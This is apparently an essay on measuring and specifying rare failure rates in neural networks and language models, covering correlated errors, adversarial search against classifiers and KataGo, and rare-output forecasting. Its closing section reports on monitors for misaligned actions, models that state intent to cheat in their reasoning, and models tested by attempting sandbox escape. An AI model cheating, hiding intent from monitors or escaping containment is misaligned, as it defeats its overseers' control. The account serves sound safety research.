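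They also measured how similar two models' writing is by checking how much space a compression program saves when it stores their texts together. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the scale for shared errors, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Choosing models with different writing patterns might therefore halve the excess agreement, though the link between similar writing and shared errors was fairly weak. A user who relies on two models also gains nothing from the second when both pick the same wrong option only because it is tempting.

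*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even stronger correlation in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier work. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, every forecaster who reasonably thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

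Shared errors can also lead many organisations to reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

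### How many votes a panel is worth

Voting helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right 95% of the time even if each model was right only 70% of the time.

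Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. If n votes have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent votes. However many voters one adds, this never exceeds 1/r.

| Panel | Votes | Worth about |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | 21 | 2.6 |
| One model asked ten times | 10 | 1.1 to 1.8 |

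The figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025). The panel of nine did not meaningfully outperform its best member, but the panel of 21 outperformed all of its members, so voting can still help when the effective number of votes is low. Errors in the panel of 21 had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, which suggests that adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula directly describes the precision of an average only when all members have equal error variances.

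### When one model checks another

A checker is useful only for catching errors it wouldn't make itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that check answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers.

A different model may therefore be a better checker than a second copy of the same one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62% of their findings, compared with 37 to 46% for reviews by different models. The difference is modest and could partly reflect how many problems each model reports.

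Repeating the check helps less than one might expect. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated an example in which half of a model's answers are wrong. The checker accepts all the right answers and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. The system returns an answer only if it passes every check. If some wrong answers are more convincing than others, so that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, the results are:

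| Number of checks | Share of returned answers that are wrong, if checks are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Errors that survive the early checks are the ones the checker tends to miss, so later checks catch fewer. If the checker always accepts the same tenth of the wrong answers, at least 9% of the returned answers will be wrong, however many checks there are. Real checkers also reject some right answers, so extra checks can make the returned answers worse. Han recommends changing the kind of checker, for example to a different model family or a tool that tests the answer directly.

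### How much a fleet's record is worth

The effective sample size also applies to test miles. If n trials come in clusters of m, and two results in the same cluster have a correlation of r, they are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent trials. For rare failures, (m − 1) · r is roughly the number of further failures in the cluster when one trial fails. Suppose a fleet drives the 275 million miles without a fatality that the RAND study called for, in clusters of 100,000 miles, each covering one city on one day. If r is 0.001, a fatal failure would bring about 100 others with it on the same day. The miles are then worth about 2.7 million independent ones, and the upper bound on the fatality rate is a hundred times as high.

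Using the smaller number in the rule of three is safe, because for a given r, no pattern of clustering makes a failure-free record more likely than this bound allows. But it can be far too cautious. If 10% of failures are shared and the rest are separate, a large fleet would soon reveal the separate ones. A bigger problem is that a failure-free record contains no information about r, so the engineers have to justify their value of r in some other way.

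Adding more cars does not provide more evidence about how often failures hit every car at once. A million cars driving continuously for a year accumulate almost 9 billion hours, but they experience only one year of storms, power cuts and software updates. A year without a fleet-wide failure shows, at 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than about three times a year on average. Showing that they happen less than once in a million hours would take 342 years without one.

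### One fix for every copy

An advantage of identical copies is that once somebody finds a fault, one repair can fix it in all of them. Suppose a fault causes each of the million cars to fail once in a million hours. The first failure will probably occur within a few hours. If the maker repairs the software across the fleet in 30 days, the fault will cause about 720 failures in total. If each car instead got the repair only after its own first failure, half of the fleet would still have the fault after 79 years. Human drivers are closer to this second case because they learn little from one another's experience.

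Waymo's problems during the San Francisco power cut mainly caused congestion, and the company later said it was updating its whole fleet to handle such outages more decisively. But a fix like this comes too late for the first event, and when all the cars respond badly to the same condition, the first event can involve all of them.

A maker could reduce the worst case by using ten different networks, each in 100,000 cars. If each network had its own trigger, 100,000 cars would fail together about once in 11 years, instead of a million about once in 114 years. This is better if the harm from a mass failure grows faster than the number of cars involved, as it does when hospitals run out of beds. However, the maker would have to test and repair ten networks, and a fault in one of them would take ten times as long to show up. If the ten networks resembled today's language models, they would share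 some triggers.

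## Why do average failure rates say little about inputs chosen by search?

So far, the inputs have come from ordinary use. If the braking network fails on one demand in a million, the maker knows how often to expect a failure in traffic, but not how hard it would be to find a scene that causes one. Someone who searches for such a scene may need far fewer than a million attempts.

### Picking from random draws

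Suppose a prankster draws N scenes at random from the reference distribution and restages one of them in front of a car. The prankster can choose the scene by any method, even with complete knowledge of the network. The chosen scene can cause a failure only if at least one of the N scenes does, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore

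P(chosen scene causes a failure) ≤ P(at least one of the N does) ≤ N · p

Choosing among N draws makes any scene at most N times as likely as before, even if the draws aren't independent, so the density ratio bound applies with W = N.

If p is 10^-6, a prankster with 1,000 scenes has at most a 0.1% chance of causing a failure. With a million scenes, the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. If the draws are independent and the prankster can test every scene on another copy of the network, the actual chance is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

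### Picking by a learned score

Selection can have the same effect when nobody wants a failure. Suppose a self-driving car generates possible manoeuvres at random, uses a second network to score their safety, and carries out the one with the highest score. One manoeuvre in 10,000 is dangerous but gets a perfect score of 100 because the second network fails to detect the danger. The network scores all the others correctly, and none of them reaches 100.

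| Manoeuvres compared | Chance that the chosen one is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

A test on random manoeuvres would show that the score is right 99.99% of the time. But the car doesn't choose manoeuvres at random, and the more it compares, the more likely it is to find one that is scored wrongly.

Smaller errors do less harm. Suppose engineers pick the best of 1,000 designs by a score that equals the design's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's score is 4.6 above the mean, but its quality is only 2.3 above the mean. In general,

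expected error of the winner = (winner's score − mean score) · σₑ² / (σ_q² + σₑ²)

where σₑ and σ_q are the standard deviations of the error and the quality. The engineers will be disappointed, but they still get a much better design than they would by choosing at random. That advantage mostly disappears if the score also gives one design in 1,000 an extra 10 points by mistake. The winner is then one of those designs 63% of the time, and their quality is hardly better than average.

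Engineers can detect the problem by testing what the system chooses instead of random candidates. If the car compares 1,000 manoeuvres each time, 30 chosen manoeuvres have a 95% chance of including a dangerous one. A random sample would need about 30,000 candidates to have the same chance.

### Search that uses feedback

The bound N · p applies only when someone chooses among random draws. Someone who can adjust an input and see how the network responds may be far more likely to find a failure.

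Suppose a scene consists of 30 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be present or absent, and the network misses the obstacle for exactly one combination. The failure probability p is then 2^-30, or about one in a billion. If the network's confidence drops a little with each feature that matches the failing combination, a tester can start from any combination, change one feature at a time and keep each change that lowers the confidence. This search finds the failure in at most 31 evaluations. The probability of finding it in 31 random draws is at most about 3 in 100 million.

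Making the failure rarer hardly makes it more difficult to find. With 100 features, the failing combination has a probability of about 10^-30, but the search still takes at most 101 evaluations. With 30 features, the failure is equally rare whether the confidence changes with each match or only when all of them match, but in the second case the tester can only guess, which takes about 500 million attempts on average.

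Neural networks usually provide plenty of feedback for a search. Anyone with the weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. An image altered using the gradient may never occur in traffic, so its density ratio can be practically infinite.

### How rare errors can be close to every input

One theory of why such searches succeed is geometric. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task in which a network has to tell which of two spheres an input lies on. The inputs are 500-dimensional (lists of 500 numbers), and the spheres have the same centre but radii of 1 and 1.3.

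A network trained on 50 million random points from two concentric spheres made no errors on 20 million more. A search guided by gradients still found errors on the same spheres. On average, the nearest error the search found was 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on such a sphere can't be far from most points, however the network works. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

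z(μ) / √n

where z(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The arrangement that keeps errors furthest from everything else gathers them all in a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the surface has to extend almost to the equator. For 500 dimensions, the formula gives:

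| Share of the sphere misclassified | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 10^-6 | 0.21 |
| 10^-9 | 0.27 |
| 10^-12 | 0.31 |

If small colour photographs with 150,000 values each behaved like points on a sphere of radius 1, an error rate of 10^-6 would put the nearest error about 0.01 away. Making errors a million times rarer, at 10^-12, would increase that distance only about 1.5 times.

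A simpler network, trained on a million points, had an even lower error rate, which Gilmer and colleagues estimated at 10^-20 in one place and 10^-11 in another. It would make no errors only if all 500 of its coefficients fell within a certain range, and 325 did not. The effects of these 325 coefficients almost always cancel out at a random point, but a search can find points where they add up. With unlimited training data, the same network learned the task perfectly. The theorem applies only to networks that make some errors, so it doesn't make vulnerability inevitable.

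*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that if classes share a sphere and one class takes up enough of it, nearly every point in that class is either misclassified or close to the class boundary.

It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) objects that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions. Mathematical distance also doesn't match human perception, so two images a small distance apart may not look alike.

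Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that geometry can't fully explain why errors are so close to typical images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the images but is 6.59 away from an image on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, though geometry would allow them to be about five times as far. Training on deliberately altered images has also made networks more robust without reducing their ordinary error rate, which would be impossible on the spheres for a network already at the limit.

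### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak opponents

Experiments with the board game Go show how much chosen inputs can matter. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches possible continuations before each move. The researchers estimate that when it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players, so an ordinary opponent would almost never beat it.

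Researchers trained new programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the weights. Training started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

One program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. When the researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule, the program lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new program against the patched KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training computation. Its results were:

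| KataGo's search per move | Games | New program's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million positions (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from about 58% to 84%.

The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges and that rarely occur in ordinary games.

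People had used KataGo widely since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before the search found it. A Go expert on the team then learned the strategy from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The attacking program also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either.

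### Defences against a fixed and an adaptive opponent

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. In one test, the resulting version won all 50 games against the original attacker while searching only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against that version searching 4,096 positions per move.

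Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They examined later versions of KataGo with more of the same practice. They put a version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender trained in turn. And they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the original design was to blame. They then trained new attackers against each:

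| Defence | Search per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| More practice, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| More practice, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Rows with the same defence show different attackers. The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick, and the others used variations on the ring. Human players find these variations about equally easy to counter, but practice against one did not reliably protect the program against the next.

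The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games in the table won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. The defender from the nine rounds also lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already met. That is a real failure rate, but its reference distribution is games against those attackers. Training the attacker that won 81% took less than 5% of the computation used for the defender.

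Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computation, and that practice against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. In their nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

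Rare failures can be found by search, but they can also turn up simply because a system handles many queries. A developer who tests a language model on 1,000 queries may want to forecast how bad the worst result will be over the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make such forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima.

Their method starts from q(x), the probability that query x leads to a failing answer. Even a query that has produced only good answers has a value of q(x), which the developer can measure by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, calculate from the model's own probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that q(x) exceeds for one query in n. The method assumes that for large n

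−ln Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

and estimates the constants C and k from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one query in 100 has a q(x) above 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has a q(x) above 10^-4. The logarithm shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in n, so the forecasts are:

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% |
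| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the values. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten, which suggests that some of the others were very far off. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

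The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For a safety assessment, overestimates are usually preferable to underestimates, though Jones and colleagues found in another experiment that the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

The chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 minus the product of the terms 1 − q(x), where q(x) is the probability that query x fails. This chance can be high even if no single query fails often. Forecasts of it from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

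The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test it on users who adapt their queries to the model's answers, and their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. If a kind of query is missing from the sample, it can have much higher values of q(x) than the formula predicts, because the ten highest values in the sample would come from the wrong part of the distribution.

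### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate p itself when it is too small to measure by ordinary testing. They estimated how often three small language models, with one, two and four layers, would produce a particular token. The inputs were random sequences, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. These inputs were the only source of randomness, because each model always produced its highest-scoring token.

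The true probabilities were between 10^-9 and 10^-5. The researchers measured them with about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. (Even the measured values are rough at the low end, since an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.)

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then reweights the results, as in accelerated testing. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Its more successful version splits the model's final internal state into two parts and recombines parts from different runs.

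Suppose a token appears only if both parts take unusual values, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the parts are independent, the token's probability is 10^-8, and 65,536 runs will almost certainly not produce it. But each unusual value turns up in about 6.6 of those runs on average, so about 43 of the 4.3 billion recombinations produce the token, which gives the right estimate. If the two unusual values always occur together, the true probability is 10^-4, and the method's estimate is 10,000 times too low.

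Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall, but it needs to find at least one failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen result, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

Many of the estimates from Wu and Hilton's methods were zero, so they adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Developers wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while recombination tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for those tokens.

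Their own method breaks a rare event into stages, using nine successively harder thresholds. If a tenth of the internal states pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing all nine is 10^-9. Each stage only has to find one-in-ten events. The method generates new states at each stage from a fitted distribution, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how good the fit is. It had less bias than recombination but more scatter between tokens.

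The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized. When they counted about as much as overestimates, the staged method did best for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied for the two-layer model. When they counted much more, recombination did best because most of its errors were overestimates.

These experiments concern single tokens from tiny models. Parulekar and Liu describe other work from 2026 that is closer to real use, including a method by Angell and colleagues. This method estimates how often repeated answers to one fixed query are harmful. It needs far fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it does not estimate which queries people will send.

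### Where an average rate still helps

An average failure rate is still informative about how often a system fails for people who aren't searching for failures. If ordinary drivers don't take the network's weaknesses into account, finding an image that makes it fail doesn't change how often their cars fail. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss ones that do matter.

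The rate is also useful when people can choose only among a limited number of random draws. If p is 10^-6, someone who picks from 100 draws has at most a 10^-4 chance of causing a failure. Limiting a user to 100 queries doesn't guarantee this bound, because the user may have prepared those queries with the help of a similar model, much as the Go expert used what the search had found.

A bounded density ratio would also cover inputs chosen by search, but such a bound is hard to obtain when someone can construct inputs freely. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment. If every possible input has a probability of at least m and engineers can show that p is below m, then no input fails, however it is chosen. For the scenes with 30 yes-or-no features, m is about 10^-9, and a computer could check all billion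 combinations. For prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, m is at most 10^-470, so engineers would have to show that p is below that.

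## How can a failure-probability requirement be written so that it can be checked?

The carmaker's specification still requires only that the braking function "fails with probability below 10^-6". Nothing that happens on the road could prove this false, because the carmaker can always reply that an incident wasn't a failure or that the driver was using the car in an unusual way. The engineers can fix the requirement by adding one missing detail at a time and asking after each addition what evidence would now count against it.

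Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, break down vague claims like "the system is adequately safe" until evidence can support or refute each part. They also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to think that a claim is false or that its support is unsound.

### Rewriting the requirement

The engineers start with the failure criterion. The function fails if it doesn't begin to brake while the car can still stop short of an obstacle. (Needless braking gets its own requirement.) They can now use a recording to establish that a failure happened, but even a hundred failures don't refute the claim without a unit of exposure. The engineers choose one demand, meaning one encounter with an obstacle that the car has to brake for, however many frames it lasts. With that unit, 30 failures in 10 million demands would convince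 nearly anyone that the claim is false.

The engineers next specify the profile. The maker's logs suggest that between 20% and 40% of customers' demands occur in the dark, so the engineers require the claim to hold for every share in that range. They limit the claim to the maker's home country and exclude falling snow. Suppose tests then find 3 failures per million demands in the dark and 0.2 per million in daylight. The overall rate is 0.76 per million if 20% of demands are in the dark and 1.32 per million if 40% are, so the claim is false because it doesn't hold at 40%. If the maker had been free to assume 20%, it would have called the claim true. A failure in snow doesn't refute the claim, but buyers in snowy countries can see that the claim doesn't cover their conditions.

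Using a range takes slightly more testing. If a third of the test demands are in the dark, neither kind of demand is more than 1.2 times as common in use as in the test. The engineers then need 3.6 million demands without a failure instead of 3 million, by the density ratio bound.

To specify which version the claim covers, the engineers list the network's weights, the camera and the software that controls the brakes. An older version's record, good or bad, then no longer counts as evidence about the claim. The list should include everything the function depends on, but the developers may not know all of it. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

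The engineers also have to separate what must be true of the car from what the maker must show. They require the long-run frequency of failures to be below 10^-6 and accept the car if a test puts the 95% upper confidence bound below that figure. Failures on the road can refute the claim about frequency, and an auditor can refute the claim about the test by finding unreported runs. Even specialists can misread the confidence level. Ladkin explains 95% confidence as a more than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property, but such a chance would be a credence, which needs a prior.

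The test result also depends on the demands being independent. The engineers therefore allow one test demand per journey and spread the journeys over many places and days. Two failures in the same town on the same evening would then be evidence against independence, because at a rate of one in a million this should hardly ever happen by chance. The average rate doesn't restrict how many cars may fail in the same hour, so the engineers need a separate limit for that.

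The claim covers only traffic in which nobody tries to fool the camera, so a printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the network doesn't refute it. A limit of 10^-6 for such patterns would be out of reach. In 2025 the National Academies reported that networks had not got much above 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test with deliberately altered images. But a maker could abuse the exclusion of deliberate attacks by blaming failures on pranksters, so the engineers count every failure unless the maker can show that somebody caused it on purpose.

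Finally, the claim expires after a year, or earlier if certain events occur, such as a third failure in the fleet. If a million owners each drive for an hour a day and need the function once every 1,000 hours, the fleet meets about 365,000 demands a year. A network exactly at the limit would then have a 0.6% chance of reaching three failures within the year. A network ten times worse would have a 71% chance, which leaves a 29% chance that its failures would not trigger a review that year.

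The full requirement now reads:

> Version 4.2 of the braking function fails on fewer than one demand in a million in the long run, in ordinary traffic in the maker's home country when snow is not falling, for any share of demands in the dark between 20% and 40%. A demand is one encounter with an obstacle that the car has to brake for. The function fails if it does not begin to brake while the car can still stop. The maker must show in a single test, with one demand per journey, that the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is below 10^-6 for every share in that range. A separate requirement covers failures that the maker can prove were caused by deliberate attacks. The claim lapses after one year, or earlier if any listed component changes, the share of demands in the dark leaves the range, or the fleet has its third failure.

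### Zhao's claim for a billing-support model

Zhao's sample claim has a similar structure, including a period of validity and limits on change. It requires a 95% upper bound below 2.5% on severe failures per conversation. A conversation ends when the customer gets an answer, the model recommends passing the case to a human, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a set length. Severe failures might include giving materially wrong billing advice, disclosing private account details, and falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved.

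In Zhao's invented result, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% and the upper bound is 2.9%. The service doesn't pass because the upper bound is above 2.5%, but its true failure rate could still be below that. Twelve failures in about 670 independent conversations would give roughly these figures. If failures continued at the same rate, about 1,400 conversations in total would be enough to pass. With no failures, 119 would be enough, compared with millions for the braking function.

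Zhao's claim does not cover dependence, which an accompanying assessment record addresses, or attacks, which need a separate security claim. It also refers to a single usage profile, though Zhao suggests a range when nobody can defend exact frequencies. Zhao gives the scoring rules and the judge their own version numbers, because a change in either can alter the measured failure rate of an unchanged service. Doing the same would improve the braking requirement.

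### What the standards ask for

In IEC 61508, numerical limits apply to a complete safety function, such as detecting an obstacle and stopping the car. Ladkin points out that the standard sets no explicit numerical limit for the software itself, because it classes software failures as systematic rather than random. However, the 2010 edition highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the strictest safety integrity level, and an annex lists how much failure-free operation existing software needs for each level.

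*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces that table. At the strictest level, it requires 300,000 clean demands for 95% confidence, or 3 billion clean hours for continuous operation. Ladkin's table requires only a tenth as much. The strictest level covers failure probabilities from 10^-5 to 10^-4 per demand. The annex's figure is enough to show that the failure probability is below the lower limit, while Ladkin's is enough only for the upper limit. A clean record of 100,000 demands would therefore satisfy Ladkin's table but not the annex's.

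Whether a failure probability should be stated per demand or per hour can depend on how much the car is driven. IEC 61508 treats a function as low-demand, and uses the per-demand scale, if it has to act no more than once a year. If emergency braking is needed once in 1,000 hours of driving, an owner who drives an hour a day needs it about every 1,000 days, which is well within that limit. A taxi driven ten hours a day needs it about every 100 days, so the hourly scale applies.

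The annex is only informative, and Ladkin considers it too thin for nonexperts to apply successfully. Its calculations assume that no past failure went undetected and that future inputs will have exactly the same distribution as past ones. To show how strict the second condition is, Ladkin describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the old records but sometimes occurs for a new customer, the software will keep failing, even though the two distributions match everywhere else.

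Newer documents deal more directly with learned systems. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault, such as when glare blinds a working camera. It distinguishes known from unknown hazardous scenarios and leaves the maker to define acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, calls for a structured assurance argument. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European aviation regulator asks applicants to define the operating conditions and give quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises. The request for bounds is the closest of these to the rewritten requirement, although such bounds are usually very loose for deep networks.

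UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, relies on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. According to the National Academies, UL 4600 requires evidence and logical reasoning for each safety claim. Bloomfield and colleagues say it sets high-level objectives without prescribing how to show that a system meets them. A maker could therefore include the rewritten braking requirement in its safety case or argue for safety another way.

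### Should anyone require such numbers?

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that failing to quantify software reliability can direct engineers to the wrong part of a system. Suppose a system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup's failure rate is 10^-2 and C's is 10^-5. Engineers commonly enter an implausibly low failure rate for the software, such as 10^-31, which makes C appear responsible for practically every system failure. But if the evidence supports only 10^-2 for the software, and the software and backup fail independently, they fail together at a rate of 10^-4. Making C perfect would then reduce the system's failure rate only from 1.1 × 10^-4 to 10^-4.

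An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough to avoid this mistake. Ashmore also shows that testing can be quick for simple programs. Each processor core ran 320 test cases a second. At that rate, a 32-core machine could run the 4.6 million tests needed for a bound of 10^-6 at 99% confidence in under eight minutes. For a controller that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, it could check all 134 million possible inputs in under four hours. Nobody can check every possible input to a network that processes camera images. Ashmore also concedes that standards are unlikely to require numbers that many developers can't obtain.

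Daniels and Tudor object that the usual calculation assumes every run has the same chance of success. A program with a counter that overflows might work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. Just before that failure, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the probability of failure per run. A program that mishandles leap days could have run for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016 before failing on 29 February 2020.

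The counter is a problem only for software that stores something between runs. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption might hold for a simple interlock without stored information, and a frozen network that judges each image separately also stores nothing between images. The leap day is a more serious objection for the braking function, because a new kind of trailer or the first snow of the year could have the same effect. The expiry date and the stated profile make this risk visible but don't remove it.

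Daniels and Tudor want developers to rely on careful processes, clear requirements and, where practicable, formal proof instead of failure probabilities. Their best evidence is that in nearly 30 years, they report, no passenger jet was lost because software developed under the main aviation software standard failed to implement its requirements correctly. This is impressive, but it is itself a record of failure-free operation, and its definition of failure is narrow. It excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software correctly followed dangerous requirements.

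They also cite a 2018 trial on car software. Human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48 errors that the organisers had planted. A formal tool from Tudor's company was much faster and found a 49th that nobody had planted. But these methods need a precise requirement to check the software against. The National Academies explain that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples, and that formal methods don't scale to large deep networks.

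The maker could also restrict the function to familiar conditions and have it warn the driver about anything unfamiliar. This requires detectors for unfamiliar conditions, which also make errors. Engineers can measure how often a detector recognises the unfamiliar objects they have collected, but the National Academies conclude that nobody can check before deployment whether those objects represent the ones the detector will meet later. If safety depends on the detector, its failure probability needs the same scrutiny as the braking network's.

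The National Academies favour measuring performance separately in each scenario and setting stricter limits where errors could do more harm. The requirement stays numerical, but this prevents good results on common roads from masking failures on rare ones. Where a limit can be tested directly, such as Zhao's 2.5%, there is little reason not to require it. For a much lower limit, a maker with 30,000 demands and no failures could report a bound of 10^-4 and separately explain why it believes the true rate is a hundred times lower. Reporting only 10^-6 would not show how much of the claim comes from tests and how much from argument.

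### What developers claimed in 2026

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star", because it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not the use of models after training. The article mentions neither a failure probability nor a reference distribution.

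One recommendation is a live monitor with "high recall", meaning it should detect a large share of misaligned actions. To check this, an assessor would need to know which set of actions the share is measured on. If a monitor catches all of 59 misaligned actions chosen at random from that set, its recall is at least 95% for actions like those, at 95% confidence. But if the actions come from an older model, the figure may not apply to a new one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

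That document, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI assesses whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. A numerical version of that judgement would have to include how often the same escape attempt defeats both the sandbox and the monitor. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. A successful attempt would show that the sandbox isn't secure, but a series of unsuccessful ones doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary training, because the models deliberately search for inputs that would let them escape.

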